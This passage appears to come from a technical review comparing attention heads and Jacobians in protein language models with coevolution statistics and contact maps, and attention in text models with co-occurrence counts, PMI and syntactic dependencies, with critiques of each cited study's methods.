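Some pairs of sites coevolve without touching. *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models* points to constraints from outside the fold, such as binding to another protein or to a second copy of the same one. A site on one copy may touch a different site on the other, although the two sites are far apart within each copy. Conversely, if two touching sites each have the same amino acid in every species, neither column varies and their MI is zero.

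Shared ancestry can also make two columns dependent when their sites are not in contact. *Synthetic protein alignments by CCMgen quantify noise in residue-residue contact prediction* (Vorberg, Seemayer and Söding, 2018) gives an example with two branches of an evolutionary tree. One branch's ancestor had the sequence DSMF and the other's had ETMF, each after one mutation at a different site. If the branches are equally large and nothing else mutates, half of the descendants start with DS and half with ET. The first two columns then have 0.69 nats of mutual information, the same as the lysine and glutamate columns, even though neither site has affected the other.

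### Average product correction

Raw coevolution matrices have stripes because some sites score high with almost every other site. *Mutual information without the influence of phylogeny or entropy* (Dunn, Wahl and Gloor, 2008) introduced the average product correction to remove this background. For each pair of columns, the correction multiplies the two columns' average mutual information (MI) values, divides by the overall average MI, and subtracts the result from the pair's MI.

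The product form removes the background if each site i has a background level uᵢ and two unrelated sites score uᵢuⱼ. The average for site i is then uᵢ times the mean of u, and the overall average is the square of that mean. Multiplying the two site averages and dividing by the overall average gives uᵢuⱼ, so the subtraction leaves zero, apart from a small error from the missing diagonal. A real coupling remains because each site is in contact with only a few others, and these contacts barely change its average.

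Vorberg and colleagues showed that scores are biased upward for more variable columns, which produces a background of nearly this form. The expected score for two uncoupled columns is roughly proportional to √sᵢ · √sⱼ, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the columns' entropies. Subtracting a term of this form removed nearly as much noise as the average product correction. Using synthetic alignments with known couplings, they estimated that entropy contributes about twice as much noise as shared ancestry.

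Shared ancestry fits the product form less well. If a tree has only two branches, all the sites that differ between them covary with each other, forming a block that the correction removes completely. A real tree has branches within branches, which produce many overlapping blocks, and a single product cannot match the sum of these blocks.

### Attention heads and contact maps

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, compared attention with contact maps in five transformers trained only on protein sequences. They counted two amino acids as a contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometers) of each other in the fold but at least six positions apart in the chain. For each head, they took all attention weights above 0.3 in 5,000 proteins and calculated the proportion that link contacts:

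p = (weights above 0.3 between contacts) / (all weights above 0.3)

The analysis excluded attention to the start and delimiter markers, which can act as attention sinks. In the best head of each model, p was between 44.5% and 63.2%. Only 1.3% of pairs in the data are contacts, so these heads picked out contacts 34 to 49 times as often as chance.

Vig and colleagues first tried two null models, one with random weights and one trained on shuffled sequences. Neither produced any attention weight above 0.3, so p was undefined. They then shuffled the weights within each row of the trained models' attention matrices, and also tested the top heads against the 1.3% background with a correction for the number of heads. These tests rule out chance, but a distance-matched baseline would have been stricter. The metric also doesn't count the contacts a head misses, and a head needed only 100 strong weights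 in the whole dataset to qualify.

As well as contacts, attention patterns reflected binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules. In one model, 22 heads directed more than half of their strong attention to these sites, which make up 4.8% of positions. Such a head attends more to certain positions whatever the query, so its pattern can be strong yet match neither coevolution nor contacts.

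Vig and colleagues also compared how attention to different amino acids is distributed across heads. Amino acids that replace each other easily in evolution tended to have similar distributions. The similarities correlated at 0.60 to 0.75 with BLOSUM62, a standard table of substitution scores, compared with −0.05 to 0.21 after shuffling.

### Models that read a whole alignment

The models above take one sequence at a time as input, but MSA Transformer takes a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Its row attention links sites within a sequence and uses the same weights for all sequences in the alignment, while its column attention links different sequences at the same site. On natural alignments, simple combinations of the row-attention heads predict contacts better than Potts models do.

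In *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022) averaged the column attention over sites and used it to predict the proportion of sites at which two sequences differ, a simple measure of how distantly they are related. Within each of 15 protein families, the prediction explained over 84% of the variance for held-out sequences. A single formula fitted on 12 families also worked on the other three. Attention from a network with random weights did much worse, so most of this agreement comes from training.

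A model that represents relatedness separately could avoid mistaking it for coevolution. To test this, Lupo and colleagues fitted a Potts model to each family and generated two synthetic alignments from it. In one, the sequences were independent. In the other, they evolved along a tree inferred from the real family. The true links were the pairs with the strongest couplings in the generating model, so the test measures recovery of coevolution, and physical contacts play no part in it. The average AUROC was:

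| Method | Independent sequences | Sequences from a tree | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts model fitted to the alignment | 0.88 | 0.64 | 27% |
| MSA Transformer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 10% |

Since chance is 0.5, the Potts fit lost 63% of its advantage over chance and MSA Transformer lost 28%. The Potts fit did better on independent sequences, as expected, since a Potts model had generated them.

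The fitting and sampling that produced the synthetic alignments blurred some features of the real protein's contact map, but these features were sharper again in MSA Transformer's predictions. Lupo and colleagues suggest that the model has learned what contact maps usually look like. If so, its predictions combine the statistics of the alignment with knowledge from training.

### The Categorical Jacobian

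Attention is only one way to extract contacts from a protein model. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced the Categorical Jacobian, which measures how the model's output responds to changes in its input. They applied it to ESM-2, a family of models trained to fill in masked amino acids in single sequences. One replaces the amino acid at position i with a, runs the model, and records how much the score for amino acid b at position j changes:

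J[i, a, j, b] = score of b at j after the change − score of b at j before it

The score is the logit, the number that enters the final softmax. Doing this for every position and amino acid gives a 20 × 20 table for each pair of positions. After centering, one takes the square root of the sum of each table's squared entries, makes the resulting matrix symmetric and applies the average product correction, as with Potts couplings.

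For a Potts model, this procedure returns the couplings exactly. Replacing c with a at position i changes the score of b at j by w(a, b) − w(c, b), and centering removes the second term. In a language model, the Categorical Jacobian serves the same purpose as the gradients in Wang and colleagues' time-series experiments, because it captures every path from input to output, not just attention. It measures dependence in the model's predictions, so it is a fourth matrix and should not be used as a measure of coevolution in the data.

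Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 1,431 proteins. For a protein of length L, they took the L/2 highest-ranked pairs among those more than 24 positions apart and calculated the proportion in contact. This precision was 0.80 for the Categorical Jacobian of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 and 0.67 for an inverse-covariance model (a relative of the Potts model) fitted to each family's alignment. ESM-2's contact head, a small predictor trained on known structures to predict contacts from the model's attention matrices, reached 0.87.

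#### Stored motifs

A single sequence contains no column statistics, so to predict such a map from one, ESM-2 must have stored the relevant information during training. To find out in what form, Zhang and colleagues masked everything except two segments of 11 amino acids each that were in contact with each other, then gradually revealed more of the sequence and tracked the contact head's predictions. When the segments were close together in the chain, the contacts were recovered for half of the pairs once about 16 neighboring amino acids were visible on each outer side. Revealing neighbors was about three times as effective as revealing random positions.

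Recovery was often sudden. In one starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted none of the contact between two helices when 13 neighbors were visible on each side, and all of it when 14 were. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 recognizes pairs of sequence motifs and looks up which of their positions depend on each other. They estimate that storing full coupling tables for 20,000 protein families would take 261 billion parameters. Storing only about four contacts per position would take 4 billion, close to the size beyond which ESM-2 improves little.

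### Averaging ten attention heads

Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, argues that computing a Categorical Jacobian, which takes thousands of model runs, is unnecessary because a few attention heads already contain the same contacts. The method ranks all heads by how precisely each predicts contacts in ten proteins with known structures. For a new protein, it makes the attention matrices of the top ten heads symmetric, applies the average product correction to each and takes their unweighted average. The 650-million-parameter ESM-2 has 660 heads, so the method uses 1.5% of them.

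The main evaluation tries to exclude proteins that the models may have seen in training. Thorstenson started with 553 structures published after September 2022 and kept the 56 with no close match in a large sequence database. Of these, 39 were long enough. Ten served to select the heads, and the other 29 were the test set. A larger benchmark of 200 proteins, drawn from the set of Zhang and colleagues, has no such protection. Precision among the top L/2 pairs, again at least 24 positions apart, was:

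| Method (ESM-2, 650 million parameters) | 200 benchmark proteins | 29 filtered proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten selected heads | 0.762 | 0.459 |
| Best single head | 0.678 | 0.396 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.733 | 0.369 |
| Average of the last ten layers (200 heads) | – | 0.303 |
| Average of all 660 heads | – | 0.163 |

The 9-percentage-point advantage over the Jacobian on the filtered proteins is statistically significant. The advantage was 5.9 to 9.4 points in three other models, but these were tested on the same 29 proteins, so the results are not independent replications. Selecting the best heads does not inflate the result, because they were selected and tested on different proteins.

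#### Labels and cost

The bottom rows of the table bear on the paper's title. The Categorical Jacobian needs no known structures. Without them, attention averaged over all heads reached less than half the Jacobian's precision. The attention matrices contain the contacts, but finding the right heads requires some contact labels. Very few labels are needed, since on average, ranking the heads on three proteins gave nearly the same top ten as ranking them on 50. Using the labels to fit a weight for each head, by regression on 50 proteins, brought no benefit either, reaching 0.457.

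The attention method runs the model once per protein, while the Jacobian method runs it 19L + 1 times for a protein of L amino acids, or 5,701 times when L is 300. On the same hardware, Thorstenson measured median times of 0.05 seconds for attention and 30 seconds for the Jacobian with the 650-million-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, attention was about 1,600 times faster.

The best number of heads to average varied between models. Thorstenson suggests that this number is small when one head is the best for most proteins. This held for AMPLIFY-350M, where precision peaked at three heads. But the rule is unreliable, because in three sizes of ESM-2 one head was the best for about 80% of proteins, yet averaging 7 to 20 heads worked best.

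#### Causal models

Both methods failed on ProGen2, a protein model that predicts each amino acid from those to its left. In the largest version, the best single head had a precision of 0.193 on the 200 benchmark proteins, and the ten-head average had a precision of 0.112. A variant of the Jacobian that measures changes in the model's internal vectors reached 0.056, though it matches the original Jacobian in ESM-2. A smaller version of ProGen2 did even worse.

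The causal mask alone does not explain this, because the later of two touching positions could still attend to the earlier one. The training task may matter more. A masked model predicts a position given all the others, so direct dependence is the most useful information. A causal model predicts without the later positions, so two positions that depend on each other only through a later one appear directly dependent. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because Thorstenson tested only two causal models, both from one family, and they also differ from the others in training data and architecture.

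### The relabeling test

The ten-head average matches the contact map, and so does the coevolution matrix. High precision therefore cannot show whether a model finds contacts through coevolution. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, designed a test that separates the two by changing the letters of the sequences without changing any of the statistics that define coevolution. It has four steps:

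1. Choose a rule that gives amino acids new letters from the same set of 20, with no two sharing a letter.
2. Apply the rule to every sequence in the alignment, leaving gaps as they are.
3. Predict contacts before and after, and take the L/2 highest-ranked pairs each time (here among pairs at least 12 positions apart).
4. Calculate the overlap, the proportion of the original pairs that are still in the list.

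Suppose the rule turns K into W and E into A. The two columns that contained K–E and E–K now contain W–A and A–W, each in half of the sequences. Their mutual information is still 0.69 nats. Column entropies and the number of differences between any two sequences also stay the same.

A Potts model fitted to the new alignment gives the same contacts. Its coupling between W and A equals the old coupling between K and E, so each 20 × 20 table has the same entries in a different order and the same sum of squares. Batra and Keluskar prove this for two standard ways of fitting the model, provided the fit penalizes all amino acids equally.

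#### Similar and dissimilar letters

They applied three kinds of rules. Random rules exchange any amino acids. In-class rules exchange only chemically similar ones, such as lysine and arginine, and can change at most 15 of the 20 letters because five have no close partner. Cross-class rules always move an amino acid to a different group. The table gives the average overlap by the number of letters the rule is meant to change:

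| Model | Rule | 2 letters | 6 letters | 10 letters | 20 letters (in-class: 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million | random | 0.702 | 0.354 | 0.100 | 0.015 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | in-class | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | random | 0.775 | 0.471 | 0.244 | 0.147 |
| MSA Transformer | in-class | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.640 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million | random | 0.559 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
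| AMPLIFY, 120 million | in-class | 0.770 | 0.671 | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Inverse-covariance Potts model | any | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After a full random relabeling, ESM-2's predictions overlapped with its original ones no more than expected by chance. On the small protein ubiquitin, its precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053, while an inverse-covariance Potts model stayed at 0.316. Larger versions of ESM-2 tolerated in-class relabeling rules better, but not random ones.

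The number of changed positions does not explain the difference between rules. In cytochrome c, an in-class rule changed 76 of 104 positions, and ESM-2 kept about 70% of its predicted contacts. Random substitutions at the same 76 positions left about 1%. This fits Vig and colleagues' earlier finding that attention heads treat interchangeable amino acids alike. In protein G, however, even in-class relabeling left only 7% of the predicted contacts.

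#### Unfamiliar input

A simpler explanation is that relabeled sequences are unlike anything in the model's training data. Batra and Keluskar measured this unfamiliarity by how much the model's probability for the sequence dropped, and larger drops went with lower overlap (rank correlation −0.70). They argue that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. Their better evidence is that the type of rule still helped predict the overlap after they accounted for the drop. They also note that under random rules the drop levels off after six letters while the overlap keeps falling, but the drop may simply stop reflecting how unfamiliar the input is beyond that point.

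### What the failure rules out

Batra and Keluskar conclude that the models depend on the identity of the letters, a dependence they call alphabet anchoring, and that contact precision does not prove coevolutionary inference. Their result shows that these models do not compute contacts from column statistics alone. ESM-2 could not have done so in any case, because its input is a single sequence without alignment columns.

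The test does not rule out the account of Zhang and colleagues. A model that stored coevolution statistics for thousands of families and retrieved them by recognizing motifs would also fail, because the relabeled motifs would match nothing it had stored. The comparison with the Potts model is also uneven, because the Potts model was refitted after relabeling and ESM-2 was not. Batra and Keluskar acknowledge that a model trained on relabeled sequences might pass, and it very likely would, because the 20 letters are interchangeable to the model before training.

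The MSA Transformer result is more informative because the model receives the whole relabeled alignment, which contains all the information that the Potts model needs. It still loses 85% of its predicted contacts, so its ability to extract coevolution from an alignment must depend heavily on familiar amino acids. The remaining 15% is well above the roughly 1–3% expected by chance for proteins of this length, so some of its predictions may rest on column statistics alone.

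Literal recall of training sequences doesn't explain the results either. When a rule swapped amino acids for others in the same chemical class, it changed 64 of ubiquitin's 76 positions and produced a sequence not found in nature. ESM-2 still predicted about two thirds of the contacts it had predicted for the original. Recognition of motifs by their chemical pattern explains this better.

#### Attention or Jacobian

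The main relabeling results use the Categorical Jacobian, so they do not directly concern attention. Batra and Keluskar repeated the test with ESM-2's contact head and got an overlap of 0.028 for random rules and 0.793 for in-class rules. Since the contact head applies fixed weights to the attention matrices, the attention it relies on must have changed. They did not test Thorstenson's ten-head average, which uses the same kind of information and would probably fail too, unless those ten heads respond differently from the contact head's weighted combination.

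The two papers are compatible. Thorstenson shows that selected heads locate contacts in natural proteins at least as well as the Jacobian does, and Batra and Keluskar show that this kind of prediction depends on natural amino acid patterns. Neither paper compares attention with a coevolution matrix pair by pair. Residue pairs that coevolve without touching, for example because they bind a partner protein, would be especially useful for that comparison, since attention to them is scored as an error when the contact map is the reference.

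They differ most over the drop in precision on Thorstenson's filtered proteins, which was 30 points for the ten heads and 36 for the Jacobian. Batra and Keluskar cite this drop as evidence that letter identity carries information independent of covariation. It cannot show that, because the filtered proteins have no close matches in the sequence database, so a model that had learned only coevolution would also have had fewer relatives to learn from. Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on the effect of overlap with the training data, because the filtered proteins may also be harder.

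## Words: attention and co-occurrence counts in text

Comparisons for text usually use a matrix with a row and a column for each vocabulary word, because sentences do not line up position by position as aligned proteins do. Some word pairs occur together thousands of times and others hardly ever, so it is easy to mistake frequency for agreement. In *Decoding Self-Attention*, Vanni, Longrée and Mayaffre (2026) found correlations of 80–97% between attention and co-occurrence counts, but much of this may come from how they added up the attention.

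### Attention summed over a corpus

Vanni and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each of three collections of text: speeches by the French president Emmanuel Macron (about 500,000 words), speeches and treatises by Cicero (550,000) and the plays of Shakespeare (1.2 million). Each model has one transformer block with two attention heads and nearly 6 million parameters. It reads 20 words at a time under a causal mask and predicts the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

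After training, they ran each model over its own training text and added up the attention between every pair of words A and B:

S(A, B) = Σ (attention from A to B + attention from B to A) / 2

The sum runs over all 20-word segments and discards direction, so S is symmetric, like a table of counts. They then counted how often A and B occur within a given distance of each other and correlated these counts with S for the 300 most frequent words. The table gives the Pearson correlations in percent, where a window of 2 means up to two words on either side.

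| Corpus | 1 word | 2 words | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macron (French) | 86.5 | 95.7 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
| Cicero (Latin) | 86.9 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 85.5 |
| Shakespeare (English) | 94.7 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 86.1 | 84.1 | 82.9 |

The correlation is highest at two words for French and Latin and at one word for English. Vanni and colleagues take this as a sign that nearby words matter most for predicting the next one. They conclude that most of the information in the attention scores corresponds to co-occurrence counts, and suggest that word frequencies could initialize or even replace attention to save computation. They note that their models are miniature and that attention has not yet been shown to add value for exploring texts.

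Vanni and colleagues also analyzed the attention table with correspondence analysis, which draws a map where words with similar rows lie close together. On Macron's speeches, the map separated pronouns and verbs such as "think" and "must" from nouns for political topics. On Cicero, it grouped the prepositions and brought out fixed phrases such as *populus Romanus*. These groupings are easy to interpret, but Vanni and colleagues note that tables of counts produce similar maps. *Explore Political Discourse with Transformers. Emergent Paradigmatic and Syntagmatic Representations* (Vanni and Mayaffre, 2026) applies the same kind of corpus-wide attention score to political speeches and adds a gradient-based method for analyzing individual predictions.

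### Counts on both sides

Every time a pair of words occurs, it adds to S. If A and B occur together n times, with a mean attention of m each time, then

S = n × m.

The study therefore correlates n × m with n. The counts on the two sides are not identical, because S comes from 20-word segments and the count table from windows of various sizes, but a pair that is frequent in one window is usually frequent in another. Take three pairs of words:

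| Pair | Co-occurrences n | Mean attention m | Summed attention S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 |

The correlation between S and n is 0.997, but mean attention correlates with n at −0.81, because this model attends most strongly to the pair that occurs least often. Someone who saw only the first correlation would wrongly conclude that the model attends most strongly to the pair that occurs most often.

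How high would the correlation be if mean attention had nothing to do with the counts? Let a be the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean, and b the same ratio for mean attention. If n and m are independent, the correlation between n × m and n is

r = a / √(a² + b² + a²b²).

Word counts are very uneven, so a is large. In many texts, the most frequent word occurs roughly twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. If words with these frequencies combined at random, a would be about 10 for pairs among the top 300. With b between 0.3 and 0.7, r is then between 0.96 and 0.82, close to the study's range of 80–97%. A correlation in that range might appear whether or not the models' attention follows the counts. Vanni and colleagues do not report how much mean attention varies between pairs, so we can't tell from this calculation which is the case.

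The Pearson correlation also mostly reflects a few pairs of very common words, like "of" and "the". With these word frequencies, the ten most frequent of the 44,850 pairs contribute about 72% of the sum of squared counts.

#### Why short windows match better

Part of the preference for short windows could also arise without learning. The segments come from a window that slides over the text. If it moves one word at a time, two adjacent words share 19 segments, while two words ten positions apart share 10.

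Suppose a model attends uniformly, so that the word at position k in a segment gives a weight of 1/k to itself and to each earlier word. Summed over all segments, the later word of an adjacent pair gives the earlier one a total weight of 2.60. The total is 0.67 for words ten positions apart and 0.05 for words 19 positions apart. Uniform attention therefore yields a co-occurrence count that favors close pairs and will match a ten-word window better than a 40-word window.

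It probably doesn't explain the peak at one or two words, though. If counts at different distances were independent, uniform attention would best match a window of about nine words, so the trained models seem to attend more locally than uniform attention does. They could plausibly have learned this, but a general preference for nearby positions is not the same as attention to particular word pairs.

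#### The zeroed half

A symmetric table contains each pair twice, so Vanni and colleagues set the diagonal and the lower half of both tables to zero. They then correlated "the two vectorized matrices" but do not specify whether they first removed these 45,150 shared zeros. Shared zeros can greatly inflate a correlation. In the earlier example with uniform random entries, they raised it from 0 to 0.6.

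Including the zeros would matter very little here because the counts are so uneven. If the standard deviation is 10 times the mean in both tables (a = 10), including the zeros raises a correlation of 0.80 to 0.801. Even if the standard deviation only equaled the mean, the correlation would rise to about 0.87. The bigger problem is that the count appears on both sides of the comparison.

### Controls that would settle it

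The control that needs the least compute is a null model, which requires no further training. It shuffles the mean attention values among the word pairs, multiplies each value by the real count of its new pair, and correlates the products with the counts. If the shuffled data also give a correlation of 0.9, the original 0.9 is not evidence that attention depends on which words are involved.

A more direct approach is to use attention per occurrence, S/n, instead of the sum. This requires a minimum count, because an average over three occurrences is mostly noise. S/n also depends on position, because the second word of a segment can attend only to itself and the first word, and so often gives the first word a large weight whatever that word is. Comparing pairs at the same distance and in the same place in the segment controls for this.

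Running an untrained model with the same architecture over the same segments would show how much of the correlation comes from the counts, the mask and the sliding window together. The untrained model's attention is nearly uniform if its initial weights are small.

The reference could also be PMI instead of counts, which corrects for the frequency of the individual words. Suppose two pairs each occur together 100 times, but chance predicts 200 co-occurrences for one and 10 for the other. Their counts are equal, but their PMI values are −0.69 and 2.30. The informative comparison is between PMI and mean attention. Summed attention rises with n, and so does PMI for words of a given frequency, so comparing those two would leave n on both sides.

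The proposal to replace attention with frequencies requires a different test. Suppose "sleeps" occurs near "the" 100 times and near "cat" 10 times. In "the cat sleeps", weights proportional to these counts would give "the" ten times as much attention as "cat", although "cat" is probably more useful for predicting the next word. To find out whether this matters, one would fix the attention weights at frequency-based values, train the rest of the model, and compare its prediction loss with those of an ordinary model and a model with uniform attention. Vanni and colleagues suggested such a hybrid model but did not train one.

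### Formulas for the weights early in training

Co-occurrence with the current word is also probably the wrong statistic for a left-to-right model, because such a model uses earlier words to predict the next one. After "the pond was full of colorful", the next word might be "fish". "Pond" helps predict it even if "pond" and "colorful" rarely occur together, because the relevant dependence is between "pond" and the next word.

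*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a statistic of this kind. It derives formulas for a transformer's weights early in training, using only statistics of the text. The model has attention layers without the usual feed-forward layers. It represents tokens as one-hot vectors and merges the query and key maps into a single matrix, whose entry (i, j) is the score that query token i gives to key token j before the softmax. A separate term adds a score for the distance between the two tokens.

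#### Three statistics

The *bigram* statistic measures how often token j directly follows token i. With N tokens in the vocabulary, it is

B(i, j) = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/N.

In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, "red" has high values with "ball", "car" and "truck".

The *interchangeability* statistic is the matrix BᵀB. Its entry is large for two tokens that tend to follow the same tokens, which often means one could replace the other. For "happy", the top entries include "sad", "excited" and "scared".

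The *context* statistic Φ measures how often token j appears anywhere before token i. For sequences of length T it is

Φ(i, j) = (1/T) Σₖ (1/k) Σₘ P(token k+1 is i and token m is j) − μⱼ

where k runs from 1 to T, m runs from 1 to k, and μⱼ makes each column sum to zero. For "fish", the top entries include "pond", "lake" and "water". The factor 1/k is the weight that uniform attention gives to each readable position, so Φ describes what a model with uniform attention reads, on average, just before each token.

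Word frequency affects all three. Mutual information and PMI compare how often two tokens occur together with the product of their frequencies. B instead compares the same count with what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely to come next. A common token such as "the" therefore has a positive value in the row for token i even if it follows i exactly as often as its overall frequency predicts. The same applies to Φ, so a match between a model's weights and these statistics may reflect word frequencies, associations between words, or both.

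#### How the weights develop

If all weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes only the output matrix, which turns internal vectors into predictions. The gradients of the other weights pass through that matrix and are zero until it has changed. The value matrices start to change at the second step, and the query–key matrices at the third. After s steps with learning rate η, the largest terms are:

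| Weights | Leading term |
|---|---|
| Output | sη B |
| Value | ½ s(s − 1) η² ΦᵀBᵀ |
| Query–key | (s(s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3)/8 + s(s − 1)(s − 2)/3) η⁴ Q |

The matrix Q combines all three statistics. At each position in the text, the product BᵀBΦ gives every earlier token a score with respect to the token that actually comes next. The score is high if the earlier token often appears in the context of the next token, or of tokens interchangeable with it. Subtracting the average score over the readable positions, then dividing by the number of those positions, gives a value for the pair of current token and earlier token. Q is the average of these values over the whole text.

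In the example, "pond" scores above average for "fish", which raises the entry of Q for the query "colorful" and the key "pond". As in the gradient result for known graphs, attention starts to move toward whatever improves the prediction, but this result concerns word types in natural text instead of fixed positions.

#### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers any number of layers L up to √T/4. The weights must start at or very close to zero, and sη, the number of steps times the learning rate, must stay below both 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L). For three layers and sequences of 200 tokens, the limit is sη ≤ 0.028, which allows five steps at a learning rate of 0.005.

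The attention pattern hardly changes over those steps. The proof shows that each row of attention weights stays within a Euclidean distance of sη/√T of uniform attention, which is less than 0.002 here. The theorem thus predicts the direction in which the query–key weights start to move, but does not describe a trained attention pattern. The bound on their error is loose. After five steps at this learning rate, it allows an error many times larger than the predicted term, so the evidence that the formula is accurate comes from experiments.

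### How well the formulas match trained models

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this type on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, for 100 passes through the data (3,200 steps). They compared the weights with the formulas at regular intervals. With a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the two never fell below 0.998 for any type of weight. These matrices have both positive and negative entries, so the high baseline similarity of non-negative matrices doesn't apply.

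With a learning rate of 0.05, the model learned much more, but the agreement declined. All the cosines were still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then, the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. The formulas therefore remain informative well beyond the five steps the theorem covers, although the weights gradually move away from them.

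They also tested whether the predicted part of the weights matters for the model's predictions. In the model trained at the higher rate, they removed from one weight matrix at a time the component that points in the predicted direction:

| Matrix changed | Lowest cosine at learning rate 0.005 | Loss after removal at learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.349 |
| Query–key (one of three layers) | 0.9995 | 5.350 to 5.361 |
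| Value (one of three layers) | 0.9992 | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Output | 0.9985 | 8.287 |

Removing the predicted part of the query–key weights had almost no effect, even though these weights matched their formula best at the lower learning rate. Im and colleagues expected the small effect because the query–key weights grow most slowly. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a matrix, so it can be near 1 for weights that are still too small to change the model's behavior. The predicted part was removed from only one layer at a time, and the other two layers might compensate. Still, the result suggests that a high similarity score is not enough to infer that the model relies on the matching structure.

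#### A practical language model

Im and colleagues then examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout its training. Because the model has feed-forward layers and multiple attention heads, they couldn't read token scores directly from its weights. Instead, they passed each token through the model alone and recorded the vector entering every layer. They then used the query and key maps, averaged over heads, to calculate a score for each pair of tokens. The reference Q came from 100,000 samples of web text.

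Early in training, the match was very strong in every layer except the first. It then declined, starting with the earlier layers, but largely persisted for many more steps. Individual heads developed at different rates. Among the three layers examined head by head, heads in the middle layer diverged from one another soonest, while those in an early layer took longer to match the formula.

Im and colleagues computed these scores by comparing the two tables' covariance matrices, which record how similar the profiles of any two tokens are, rather than the tables' individual entries. Like CKA computed from attention matrices, this comparison does not test whether a token's profile gives weight to the same tokens in both tables. Each token entered the model alone, so the analysis describes associations between tokens stored in Pythia's weights, not its attention to words in a sentence.

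### Dependence within a sentence

Counts, PMI and the three statistics of Im and colleagues all assign one value to a pair of words for the whole corpus. But the relationship between two words changes from sentence to sentence. In an example from *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021), "crows" is the subject of "retreated" in "I see that the crows retreated" but not in "The mongoose pursued by crows retreated".

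They therefore defined a contextualized PMI that depends on the rest of the sentence. A masked language model such as BERT predicts word i twice, once with word j visible and once with word j masked as well:

CPMI(i; j) = log ( p(word i | all other words) / p(word i | all other words except j) )

If seeing "theory" raises the probability of "realistic" from 0.005 to 0.02, the CPMI is ln 4 = 1.39. Calculating the CPMI for every pair of words in a sentence gives a matrix that could serve as a reference for the attention in that sentence.

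#### Comparison with grammar

Hoover and colleagues wanted to know whether words that depend on each other statistically are also linked grammatically, as a verb is to its subject. They used the same kind of test as Zhang and Hashimoto, joining the words of each sentence into a tree along the highest CPMI values, on 1,700 annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The table gives the proportion of annotated links that each method found:

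| Method | All links | Links between adjacent words | Longer links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Link every word to the next | 0.49 | 1 | 0 |
| PMI without context (Word2Vec) | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| CPMI from BERT large | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| CPMI from DistilBERT | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| CPMI from XLNet base | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

Most of the CPMI trees beat the PMI tree, so context helps, but none beats simply linking adjacent words. About half of the annotated links join neighbors, which accounts for much of CPMI's success. The trees from BERT large recovered 81% of the links between neighbors but only 13% of the longer ones, barely above chance. The trees from XLNet recovered fewer short links and more long ones. Hoover and colleagues suggest that this is because XLNet learns to predict words in many orders, often without their immediate neighbors.

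The result depends somewhat on the language. A multilingual version of BERT did slightly better than the adjacent-word rule for German (0.46 against 0.42) and Spanish (0.48 against 0.45), but worse for Korean (0.49 against 0.58) and Turkish (0.48 against 0.55).

Hoover and colleagues also tried several ways to make the statistics match grammar more closely. Word meanings might obscure grammatical structure, so they calculated CPMI for parts of speech instead of words, but the best score was again 0.48. Adding a training objective that reconstructs syntax trees raised the score of a smaller, non-transformer model only from 0.44 to 0.45. When they trained a BERT model from scratch, its match with grammar peaked at about 100,000 steps, although its predictions kept improving until about one million.

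#### Actual words or possible words

Zhang and Hashimoto's results seem to contradict this, because conditional MI scored 58.74% and linking adjacent words scored 54.13%. One difference is that their main test used sentences of at most ten words. On a sample of longer sentences, averaging 24 words, conditional MI had a smaller lead, finding 50.6% of the links while the adjacent-word rule found 47.7%.

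The choice of statistic explains more. CPMI uses only the two words that occur in the sentence. Conditional MI averages over the words that could stand in those two places. Zhang and Hashimoto estimated this average by having BERT repeatedly refill both places. Without the averaging, their score fell to 52.4% on the short sentences and 44.8% on the longer ones, below the adjacent-word rule both times. The two studies therefore agree that CPMI does not beat that rule. Averaging over possible words brings the dependencies somewhat closer to grammar.

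The gain over adjacent words comes from particular kinds of links. The table shows the percentage that each method found in 5,000 further sentences:

| Type of link | Conditional MI | Linking adjacent words |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and direct object | 59.0 | 30.3 |
| Items joined by "and" or "or" | 43.4 | 7.6 |
| Passive verb and subject | 33.8 | 0.5 |
| Parts of a number | 50.6 | 92.6 |
| Conjunction and the item it attaches to | 31.4 | 41.1 |

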